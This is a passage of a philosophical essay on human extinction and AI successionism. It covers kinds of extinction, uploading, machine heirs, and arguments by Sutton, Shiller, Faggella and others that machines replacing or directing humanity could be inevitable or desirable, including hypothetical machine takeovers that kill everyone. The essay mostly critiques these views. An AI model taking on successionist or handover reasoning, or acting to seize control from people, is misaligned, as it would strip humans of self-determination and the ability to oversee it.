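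The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. MacAskill thinks that even a world free of today's worst problems, with plenty of everything people now want, might be a tiny fraction as good as the best possible future. If such a world would instead be 90% as good, the result reverses. With the same 80% chance of survival, removing the risk would gain 18% of the best possible value, while perfecting the future would gain only 8%.

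Improving the future is also worth less if the future is short. If extinction remained a 20% risk in every century, a reform that made life better for as long as humanity lasted would help for only a few centuries. Anyone who hopes for longer-lasting benefits has to assume, as Bostrom does, that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will end if humanity survives it.

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that flourishing is hard to work on. People know some ways to make a pandemic or the theft of an AI model less likely, but they know much less about how to improve a civilisation thousands of years from now. So although he believes more is at stake in flourishing than in survival, he claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark" as priorities.

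## When humanity is replaced, is that extinction or a transition

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He would be surprised, he wrote, if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was less definite about what this end would involve, and his essay discusses the possibilities that people die, turn into something else, or lose their leading place.

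Vinge considered the physical extinction of the human race possible, but not the most frightening outcome. He thought superhuman minds might still need components with roughly human abilities, and might use some of them only to process signals. Others might be very human-like, but so devoted to a single task that they would belong in a mental hospital today. These components might be the closest thing left to a human being, even if none of them were flesh and blood.

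In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, "humans themselves would become their own successors". People might do this by improving their brains biologically or by linking themselves so closely to computers that the combination was superhuman. Some people would stay as they were, and he hoped they would be treated well.

People could also lose their leading place without dying or changing. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In an essay ten years earlier, which Klainerman quotes, he predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Losing that leading place would end the human era, but it would be disempowerment rather than extinction.

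### Torres's six kinds of extinction

Torres, in *Human Extinction*, distinguishes at least six ways humanity could go extinct. In a 2023 Salon article, Torres defines terminal, final and normative extinction, the three that matter most in debates about advanced technology.

| Kind of extinction | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Demographic | The human population dies out |
| Phyletic | The human species changes into another species |
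| Terminal | The human species disappears forever, whether or not anything succeeds it |
| Final | The human species disappears forever and leaves no successors |
| Normative | Humanity has successors, but they lack some important attribute or capacity |
| Premature | Humanity disappears before it reaches some important goal |

Demographic extinction is not always terminal. Suppose a plague kills everyone in 2100, and a century later machines raise children from frozen embryos. The population would have been zero for a hundred years, but the species would not have disappeared forever. Phyletic extinction can happen without demographic extinction, because a population can change into a new species without dying out.

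Final extinction always includes terminal extinction, but terminal extinction isn't final if humanity has successors. Normative extinction requires successors, so it can't happen at the same time as final extinction, but it could come first if the successors lacked something important and later died out.

Premature extinction always occurs together with another kind of extinction, because "premature" only describes the timing. Whether an extinction is premature depends on what goal humanity was supposed to reach first. If the goal is Bostrom's technological maturity, extinction in the next few centuries would probably be premature. Someone who thinks humanity has already achieved what matters most could disagree without disputing any fact about what happened.

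### Species that change and species that die out

The glossary entry *extinction* from IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. By this test, the earlier human species that became *Homo sapiens* are extinct, like the dodo. But everyone alive in 1800 has died too, and nobody calls them extinct, because they had descendants.

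A species can disappear by evolving into another, which biologists call phyletic extinction or pseudoextinction. The whole lineage may gradually change into a new species, or it may split into branches. Our ancestors are extinct only in this sense, whereas the dodo died out without leaving a successor species.

The difference between extinction and transition can be a matter of degree. Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, but most people outside Africa inherit one or two per cent of their DNA from them, so the Neanderthal line did not end completely.

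No chain of parents and children connects people to the machines they build, so *Homo sapiens* could not change into a machine in the way that an earlier species changed into *Homo sapiens*. If people vanished and their machines remained, a biologist would conclude that the species had died out and left artefacts behind.

But a thinking machine could inherit things that a dam can't, such as language, knowledge and perhaps values. Klainerman doubts that today's language models inherit as much as they seem to. They learn from texts, which record ideas people have already put into words but leave out the thinking that produced them. The models also lack hunger, pain, fear and desire, which he believes shape human thought. His point about bodies is stronger than his point about texts. Children also learn from books without access to the authors' thoughts, but they do have bodies like the authors'.

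An upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer by reproducing the brain's computations, would be more closely related to humanity than other machines. If the process worked as Bostrom describes, the upload would keep the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It would then seem more like a continuation of that person than a descendant.

### Five test cases

*Homo sapiens* disappears in all five cases below. If nobody ever brings the species back, each case is a terminal extinction. The last column assumes that *Homo sapiens* itself, not its successors, has to reach the goal.

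| Case | How the species ends | Final extinction? | Normative extinction? | Premature extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes change slowly over a million years | Phyletic | No | Only if the descendants lack something important | Unlikely after so long |
| Everyone chooses to upload their mind | Demographic | No | Only if uploads lack something important, such as consciousness | Only if people had not yet reached the goal |
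| The last generation chooses machine heirs and has no children | Demographic | No | Only if the heirs lack something important | Only if people had not yet reached the goal |
| Machines kill everyone, then build a flourishing civilisation | Demographic | No | Not if the machines have everything important | Very likely, if it happens soon |
| Machines kill everyone and feel nothing | Demographic | Only if unfeeling machines don't count as successors | Yes, if they do count and feeling is important | Very likely, if it happens soon |

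Slow genetic change might turn humans into a new species over a million years, or about 40,000 generations of 25 years each. Every child would belong to the same species as its parents, so *Homo sapiens* would not end on any particular day, and nobody would die because of the change. People who say that humanity would have survived are relying on biological descent. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not consider humanity extinct then, especially since the new species would probably be more capable. She also notes that scientists use "human" for every member of the genus *Homo*, so a later species of *Homo* would still be human in that sense.

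Descent alone may not be enough for humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. The victims would still be *Homo sapiens* and could still have children, but they could no longer use complex language, compose music or make scientific discoveries. She concludes that humanity would have ended even though the species had not. If slow genetic change had the same result, few people would find the unbroken line of descent reassuring.

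**Voluntary uploading.** People disagree mainly about whether individuals would survive uploading. If an upload is the same person as before, all eight billion people could upload and survive, although their species would be extinct. They would all have died if an upload is only a copy, even though they consented and perhaps expected to survive.

Suppose a scanner copies a woman's mind without damaging her brain. She gets up from the chair, and the upload remembers sitting down in it and believes it is the woman. She would probably object to being killed, even if the upload kept running. This suggests that uploading doesn't move a person into a computer, and destroying the brain during the scan wouldn't seem to change that. Others reply that a person survives wherever her memories and character continue, so both the woman and the upload would be continuations of her. Testing the upload couldn't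 settle the disagreement, because both sides expect it to have the same memories and behave in the same way.

Even a successful upload might not remain the same person. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow to live indefinitely. He wondered how much fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the person it used to be. If uploads could also copy themselves and merge, there might be no definite answer to how many of the original eight billion people were still alive.

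**Machine heirs.** No individual survives in this case, and no biological line continues, so people who call it a transition have to rely on inherited values and culture. Similarly, a couple who adopt may pass on their language, beliefs and family stories to a child who shares none of their recent ancestry, so that their family continues culturally but not biologically.

Frick imagined the opposite case, discussed in *‘Humanity’*, in which each human generation starts from scratch and doesn't know the previous one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Machines that knew human history and carried on humanity's unfinished work would preserve some of what those generations lose, although the machines would have no human ancestors.

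Finneron-Burns would still say that humanity had ended. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so uploads and other machines don't qualify even if they can do everything that people can. To explain why she includes bodies, she uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. She suggests it matters to us that beings of our own kind are the ones reasoning, creating culture and flourishing, because we feel a kinship with them. This explains the appeal of the narrower definition, but kinship doesn't always depend on biology. The last generation of humans might feel closer to machines they had raised than to human descendants a million years away.

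Both voluntary cases also require almost everyone to agree. If only 1% of today's population refused to upload or insisted on having children, 80 million people would remain and the species would carry on. Successors would live alongside *Homo sapiens* instead of replacing it, so there would be no extinction of any kind.

If machines killed everyone and then flourished, their world after a thousand years might look exactly like one where people had chosen machines as their heirs. In both, the extinction is terminal, because *Homo sapiens* has died out, but not final, because its successors are thriving. Torres's terminal, final and normative kinds of extinction depend on what is left afterwards, so they don't distinguish a chosen extinction from a massacre. People who call only the chosen one a transition are mostly thinking of consent.

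They might also say that killers can't be heirs. English law generally bars a murderer from inheriting from his victim, but a man who murders his father is still his father's son. Similarly, people could deny that the machines are rightful heirs and still accept that they came from humanity and replaced it. The machines may also have inherited fewer human values than they seem to have, since they rejected one of the most important when they killed their makers.

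**Machines that kill everyone and feel nothing.** The killing is the same as in the previous case, so consent can't explain why this might be a different kind of extinction. Two people could agree on every detail of what happened and still classify it differently if they disagree about which values and capacities a successor has to inherit. If any machine that comes from humanity and takes its place is a successor, the extinction is not final, though it is normative for anyone who considers feeling important. If a successor has to be able to feel, the machines don't count and the extinction is final.

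An outside observer might also be unable to tell which of the two violent cases had occurred, because machines that feel nothing could still write poems about grief, bury their broken robots and claim to be happy.

### What "humanity" covers in existential-risk definitions

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and in 2013 he explained that by "humanity" he meant this, not a particular biological species. *‘Humanity’* reports that he saw no reason to suppose that the concept of a species corresponds to what people have reason to value. He wrote that if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have children with people like us, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense.

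Ord also uses "humanity" broadly. He writes about humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. If people somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he wants his definition to include them.

On either definition, a terminal extinction may not be an existential catastrophe. Slow genetic change, uploading and machine heirs would all end *Homo sapiens*, but Earth-originating intelligent life would continue, and its potential might survive. If machines murdered all eight billion people and then achieved most of what the future could have held, the murders would not count as an existential catastrophe. This follows from how the term is defined and does not excuse the murders.

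If machines that feel nothing replaced humanity, Earth-originating intelligent life would survive in Bostrom's sense, because the machines would be intelligent and would come from Earth. The replacement could still be an existential catastrophe by his definition if most of that life's potential was lost. By Ord's definition, humanity would have ended if a being without feelings can't be a moral agent.

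People easily confuse the broad and narrow meanings of human extinction. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*, then lists it as one of Ord's three main types of existential catastrophe. But if uploads were moral agents, universal uploading could destroy the last *Homo sapiens* without ending humanity in Ord's sense.

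Torres objects that the broad meaning hides a serious disagreement. In Salon, Torres argues that "human extinction" has an unusual meaning within a group of movements that includes longtermism and transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings radically through technology. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive and someone who wants machines to replace it could both promise to prevent human extinction. Torres calls the supporter of replacement a pro-extinctionist, and also uses the term for people who want to create a posthuman species, because *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans.

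A well-known public warning has the same ambiguity. In 2023, as Klainerman recounts, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement doesn't specify whose extinction, so a person who would welcome worthy machine successors could have signed it in good faith.

Bostrom and Ord can reply that they say openly what they mean by "humanity", and that the narrow meaning has strange results of its own. If every terminal extinction were an existential catastrophe, slow genetic change would be one too, though no generation would notice anything wrong. They can add that using the broad meaning doesn't commit anyone to wanting *Homo sapiens* to disappear.

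This reply defends the definitions convincingly, but most people who hear a warning about human extinction have never read them and will assume it means the extinction of their own species. Writers can avoid the confusion by specifying whether they mean terminal or final extinction. Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism is harder to assess because it depends on a prediction about how posthumans would treat unaltered humans. Vinge hoped unaltered humans would be treated kindly, and if posthumans let them survive, creating posthumans would not cause any extinction. If not, the creators of posthumans would have helped to end *Homo sapiens*, whether or not they had wanted to.

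## Whether good successors would make up for the loss of humanity

Some people think that machines could replace humanity and be so much better than humans that the change would be no loss, or even a triumph. This view, usually called AI successionism, mixes the claims that replacement is inevitable, that it is permissible, and that it is desirable. None of these claims follows from the others. Death is inevitable, but few people want to die. A family may be entitled to sell its house and still regret the sale. It might be desirable for a miser's fortune to go to a hospital, but nobody may rob him to make that happen.

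### Machines as humanity's children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would carry human culture forward without human bodies and improve far faster than biology allows. He called them the children of our minds, the best-known image of successionism. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, but thought the machines would eventually pursue their own goals and humans would "silently fade away".

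Most of this is a forecast, but comparing the machines to our children makes it sound welcome, since good parents want their children to outgrow them. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because parents die of old age whether or not they have children, while humanity has no fixed lifespan and might live alongside its machines for a very long time.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that AI systems are literally our descendants. He draws on the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which a thing's descendants are later, similar things that inherit a tendency to produce more of their kind. DNA is one way to pass on this tendency, and culture is another. By this definition, even a pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction has descendants, though the chain soon stops. Hanson thinks descendants most deserve our indulgence if they inherit many of our features,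 need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI to do well on all four counts.

An AI that killed everyone would fail one of these tests badly, because humanity's other descendants include all human children. Also, the fact that evolution favours a tendency doesn't show that people should value it. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, but they also tend to fight over mates. A commenter on the post doubts that people care about descendants as such, and thinks they care about particular human beings and about humanity.

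### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

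The first step is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a world government doesn't prove that a ban on superintelligence would fail. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though the world has never had a common government. A ban on superintelligence would, however, be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons and would have to last much longer. The last step fits the relationship between humans and chimpanzees better than relationships among humans, since the cleverest people rarely run the country.

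Even if all four steps of Sutton's argument are right, they support at most the disempowerment of ordinary humans, not extinction. Most people would still consider enhanced humans human, and beings that lose power can survive.

Sutton also wants people to feel good about succession. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring or as strangers. Patel accepted the four steps but not the optimism. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were descendants. He wanted to give AI good values first, as parents do with children. Sutton replied that humanity's own record is poor, that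 most people have little influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that nobody is entitled to decide how the whole future should go.

Towards the end, Sutton added that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his main claim that succession is inevitable, because people can't volunteer for something they can't refuse. Arguing about whether to allow succession only makes sense if people can still refuse it, and in that case they need a reason to agree, which Sutton's four steps don't provide.

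### Shiller's argument that replacement is desirable

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can create artificial beings with significantly better lives than humans, and do so with fewer resources, they should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for these beings.

He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out humanity's faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be fulfilled. Evolution selected humans for survival, but a designer could aim directly for happiness.

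His moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we ought to make later generations much better off when we can do so without giving up very much ourselves, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller defends it by comparing it with a principle he expects most people already accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. That principle rules out heavy pollution, for example. But whether we pollute also affects who is born, as in Parfit's case of the nuclear waste, so the pollution can be wrong only because it leads to less well-being than another choice would. Shiller sees no good way to accept this as a reason against pollution but reject it as a reason for creating happier beings.

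The last step concerns resources. Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion humans, each with 50 units of well-being, or 100 billion artificial people with 90 units each. Land and energy would then produce much more well-being if they went to artificial people. Shiller also cites the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Shiller sees no reason to exclude artificial children from that choice.

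The replacement Shiller describes would involve no force or suicide. People would have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He calls this the "good and decent" choice, but doesn't claim that it is a duty or that anyone should lose the right to have children. It would also have to be comfortable for us, because his principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. He suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial children for company.

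He answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life better. He replies that designers could include exactly the right amount of both, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had it. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that perfected humans would still need food and space, and that repairing an old design is usually harder than starting again. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do.

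Shiller's second assumption has lost the most plausibility over time. AI developers can't yet reliably give their systems the goals they intend, so leaving out every vice is unlikely to be easy. Anyone who accepts premise 2, that humans could lose control of AI during an intelligence explosion, already has a reason to reject this assumption.

The moral premise is also less secure than the comparison with pollution suggests. Few people think a healthy couple should use a stranger's embryo to have a slightly happier child, although nearly everyone thinks the couple shouldn't expose their own future child to poison. We may owe a good life to whatever descendants we have without having to replace them with better ones. Shiller would call this a bias, and it is hard to prove him wrong, but he hasn't shown that people who condemn pollution must agree with him.

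Shiller's argument is weakest as a case for complete extinction. On the figures above, keeping 10,000 humans would use only a millionth of the Earth's resources, so going from a few thousand people to none would gain almost nothing. He accepts that a "token number" of people in small communities would fit the spirit of his proposal. His argument therefore supports a much smaller human population rather than extinction.

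### What would make a successor worthy

Most successionists would welcome only certain kinds of machine as successors. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hosts events and interviews about what he calls a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". A Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes one of these events, held in San Francisco with about 100 guests.

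Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and forms of experience, which he calls autopoiesis. His definition leaves open whose preference counts. If Faggella would gladly step aside for a machine and his neighbour would not, the machine is a worthy successor for Faggella but not for his neighbour, and the definition doesn't help them decide whether to build it.

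The astronomer Martin Rees appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the podcast's summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance to seed a more diverse future, rather than losing our species. The condition in the title matters because our successors might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a world of digital minds that compete economically and replace more and more of their own mental functions with efficient modules that feel nothing. The result could be a civilisation with astonishing technology and nobody to enjoy it, which he calls a Disneyland without children. Replacing humanity with that civilisation would lose everything totalists care about, because it would contain no well-being.

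Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, and some scientists doubt that present kinds of AI could be conscious even in principle. According to *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, a post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, the neuroscientist Anil Seth is among those who argue that consciousness requires autopoiesis, meaning that a system builds and maintains itself as living cells do, and that AI systems don't do this. Schwitzgebel sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis, and describes an AI system that would meet the requirement minimally. If he is right, the requirement doesn't rule out machine consciousness, but meeting it wouldn't prove that a machine feels anything.

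This uncertainty is a reason to wait, even for someone who finds Shiller's argument convincing. By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, spending a century studying consciousness would lose almost none of the future's value, while replacing humanity too early with machines that feel nothing could lose all of it. An intelligence explosion would make it much harder to take that century, so people who hope for worthy successors have as much reason to fear one as everyone else.

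Good successors would need more than consciousness, since a conscious being can live in agony or spend eternity on something pointless. Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future without a detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He compared human values to a telephone number: dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to somebody 90% like the person you wanted. In one of his examples, a mind with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

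The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees a worthwhile future. But it concerns minds that fail to inherit human values, and AI systems that learn from human writing may inherit some of them. Whether they inherit enough is partly a factual question. The phone-number comparison also assumes that one missing value ruins everything. Human cultures have very different values, yet most people don't consider life in a foreign culture worthless. Losing a taste for music might not be disastrous, though losing boredom might be.

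Christiano examined the middle ground in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*. He separated the question of whether an unaligned AI, meaning one that doesn't try to do what people want, deserves moral concern from whether it would be a good successor. Even a cruel man deserves not to suffer, but making him king would be a mistake. Similarly, people might owe an AI system kindness without having to give it control of the future.

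Christiano also thought that people trust future machines too readily because they picture them as children. He argued that it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe pursuing its own strange kind of profit, rather than machines that make their own strange kind of art. He didn't rule out that this could be valuable, but he didn't think anyone should assume it. His comparison fits current AI development better than Moravec's, since companies train their systems largely to do profitable work.

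Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, give successors a more modest role. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, so people should try to prevent human extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on. Someone can support this precaution without wanting to use it. It would be much less effective against a hostile superintelligence, which would probably want the successors' computers for itself.

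### Whether good heirs need our consent

Suppose a machine meets all these conditions. Most of the eight billion people alive today still haven't agreed to be replaced. If the machine killed them, the good future it went on to have would not compensate them. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others has still committed murder, even if more people survive as a result.

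The problem remains even if nobody dies. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 2026) describes an idea that is more popular than extinction among people who work on AI in San Francisco. They call it "handover", and it means that humanity should survive but let a benevolent AI direct its future. Teslo objects that most of humanity would never have consented to such a regime, and that it is unclear what democracy could mean under it. She also quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected permanent disempowerment and called it "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying. We can't infer from one anonymous remark how common that attitude is.

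*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and for choosing systems whose values change as they reflect on morality. The last condition makes the others harder to rely on. Tests can show what an AI values today, but reflection is meant to let those values change, and the AI might, for example, come to accept Shiller's argument.

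Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes handing power over to AI. In a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, he notes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argues, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency, and the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. This is a good answer to the idea that a wise enough machine has a right to rule, but it doesn't explain how people would keep control. Thezvi thinks that nobody has a plan for that, and that every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

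Unanimous consent to permanent machine rule is practically impossible, and a majority vote for it would bind people who voted against it and everyone born later. Voters can usually remove a bad president, but nobody could correct this choice. That is a reason to require much more agreement than usual, or to hand over only powers that people can take back.

### The charge of speciesism

Successionists often reply that preferring humans is a prejudice. In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous as a term for giving animals' interests less weight merely because they belong to another species. Shiller similarly warns that attachment to our own existence biases us in favour of our own sex, race or species. Elon Musk has often said that the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist when they argued about whether machines should replace people. This is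 only Musk's account, but it has made the word popular in discussions of AI.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argued that loyalty to human beings isn't like racism. Racists rarely give "he is white" alone as a reason, and usually invent some other difference, such as intelligence, to justify themselves. But people openly give and accept "she is a human being" as a reason for helping a stranger. Williams also denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans matter more or less than anything else. People value things from their own point of view, and he saw nothing irrational in this.

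Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who come to Earth, study human history and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Some humans might accept the aliens' reasoning and help them. Williams thought the right question for these people was "Whose side are you on?" If the aliens have correctly added up everyone's well-being, a totalist seems to have no good objection to their plan, but most people would fight them anyway.

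Williams's example makes it reasonable to resist, but it doesn't settle how far loyalty should go. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to get more food. Likewise, if conscious machines already existed, loyalty to humanity wouldn't justify torturing or enslaving them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which Sutton made a similar point, arguing that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

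None of this requires anyone to create such machines or give them control of the world. Not creating a machine doesn't wrong it, at least if person-affecting theorists are right. Rejecting speciesism also protects humans, because if consciousness and reason give a being of any species the right not to be killed, then humans have that right against their successors.

Even if our successors mattered more than we do, it wouldn't follow that they should replace us. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel notes that most philosophers put humans at the top of the moral scale, but asks whether other beings could stand higher. Suppose a machine's life were worth ten human lives. It would make sense to save the machine first from a burning building, but that wouldn't entitle it to take a person's home because it would enjoy the home ten times as much. Justifying replacement this way also requires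 the claim that people must give up what they have whenever somebody else could make better use of it, and very few people live by that rule.

Besides Williams's defence of what humans may prefer, there is a second argument, which concerns what would be lost. If, as Frick believes, humanity has final value, better machines might not make up for its loss. A museum that burned a Vermeer to make room for a finer painting would still have destroyed something irreplaceable. Shiller asks what this irreplaceable quality could be if machines can have every ability that humans have. He considers naturalness, which machines lack by definition, but thinks it arbitrary to treat this as a chief virtue. Defenders of final value can reply that the Vermeer is valuable as the particular thing it is, with its own history, even if it has no quality that a better painting would lack. People seem to value many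 things this way.

### Who wants humanity replaced

Musk has become the best-known example of the change in mood. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it.) According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), he posted on 5 October 2026 that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition" for such a bootloader. The AI researcher Gary Marcus concluded that Musk, the world's richest man, was ready to replace humans with machines. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) interpreted the post similarly, but warned readers to be very sceptical of Musk's statements. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine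 Intelligence* (2026) added that he still has concerns about AI safety.

The post doesn't mention extinction, and parents can say their children's success would be a great achievement without agreeing to die. But the post's measure of humanity's success is what happens to machines, which is very different from the hope Musk expressed in 2014.

Ginevra Davis's essay in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* develops the same image more explicitly, and Teslo quotes its claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Evidence about how many people in the industry agree is mostly second-hand. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays a Wall Street Journal essay, not a survey. The essay, by David A. Price, is about "cheerful apocalyptics" who don't mind if machines replace us. Teslo has overheard similar remarks in San Francisco but thinks the view is unpopular.

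*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who work on AI and know its dangers find it painful to think about both, so ideas that make replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable are likely to spread among them. This could well be true, and it would explain why Sutton's optimism is popular. But it would not refute any of his four steps, because people can hold a correct belief for comforting reasons.

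Torres thinks attention to successionists hides the larger group of pro-extinctionists who want to *become* posthuman, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres notes that many of them strongly oppose letting a separate AI displace us, and that some say ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this "coexistence view" totally implausible, because posthumans would see humans as useless consumers of scarce resources.

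That prediction assumes that posthumans would value humans only for their usefulness. People care for elderly relatives and maintain nature reserves for other reasons, and a small human population would use almost none of an advanced civilisation's resources. But humans have also driven many species to extinction through indifference, and unaltered people would have no way to enforce any promise posthumans made. Torres has a good argument that coexistence would be precarious, but the label "pro-extinctionist" groups Shiller, who rules out force, with somebody who would welcome a massacre.

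### A peaceful replacement and a violent one

Suppose first that everyone freely chooses to raise machine children, and the last human dies in comfort 120 years later. Shiller would approve, the change would be voluntary, as Sutton demands, and the objection from consent would disappear. Williams's question would also lose most of its force, since nobody would have attacked us and there would be no sides to choose. The main remaining objections are that the machines might feel nothing or value the wrong things, and that something irreplaceable would have ended.

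The choice would have to be free, however. If AI had taken most people's jobs and they could no longer afford children, a falling birth rate would be weak evidence of what they wanted. Gradual disempowerment could produce this kind of extinction, and an outside observer might mistake it for the peaceful one.

Suppose that machines kill everyone in a week and then build a civilisation as happy as ours. Shiller's argument does not support this, because it applies only when the harm to existing people is comparatively small. The machines also fail Faggella's definition, because the victims did not "gladly prefer" them as successors. Of the views considered here, only a totalism with no limits on what one may do to people implies that the massacre was worth it, provided the machines' lives were good and numerous enough to outweigh eight billion deaths. Many people will see this as a reason to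 reject that kind of totalism, or at least to add a rule against murder.

Even an unrestricted totalist should expect violent successors to be bad ones. Suppose that half of all possible superintelligences would be good successors, and that 1% of the good ones but 50% of the bad ones would kill everyone to get control. A superintelligence that killed everyone would then have only about a 2% chance of being a good successor. These percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever good successors are much less willing to kill than bad ones. A takeover that kills everyone and leads to a wonderful civilisation is possible, and imagining one is a useful test of moral theories, but anyone who sees the killing begin should assume that the successors will be bad.
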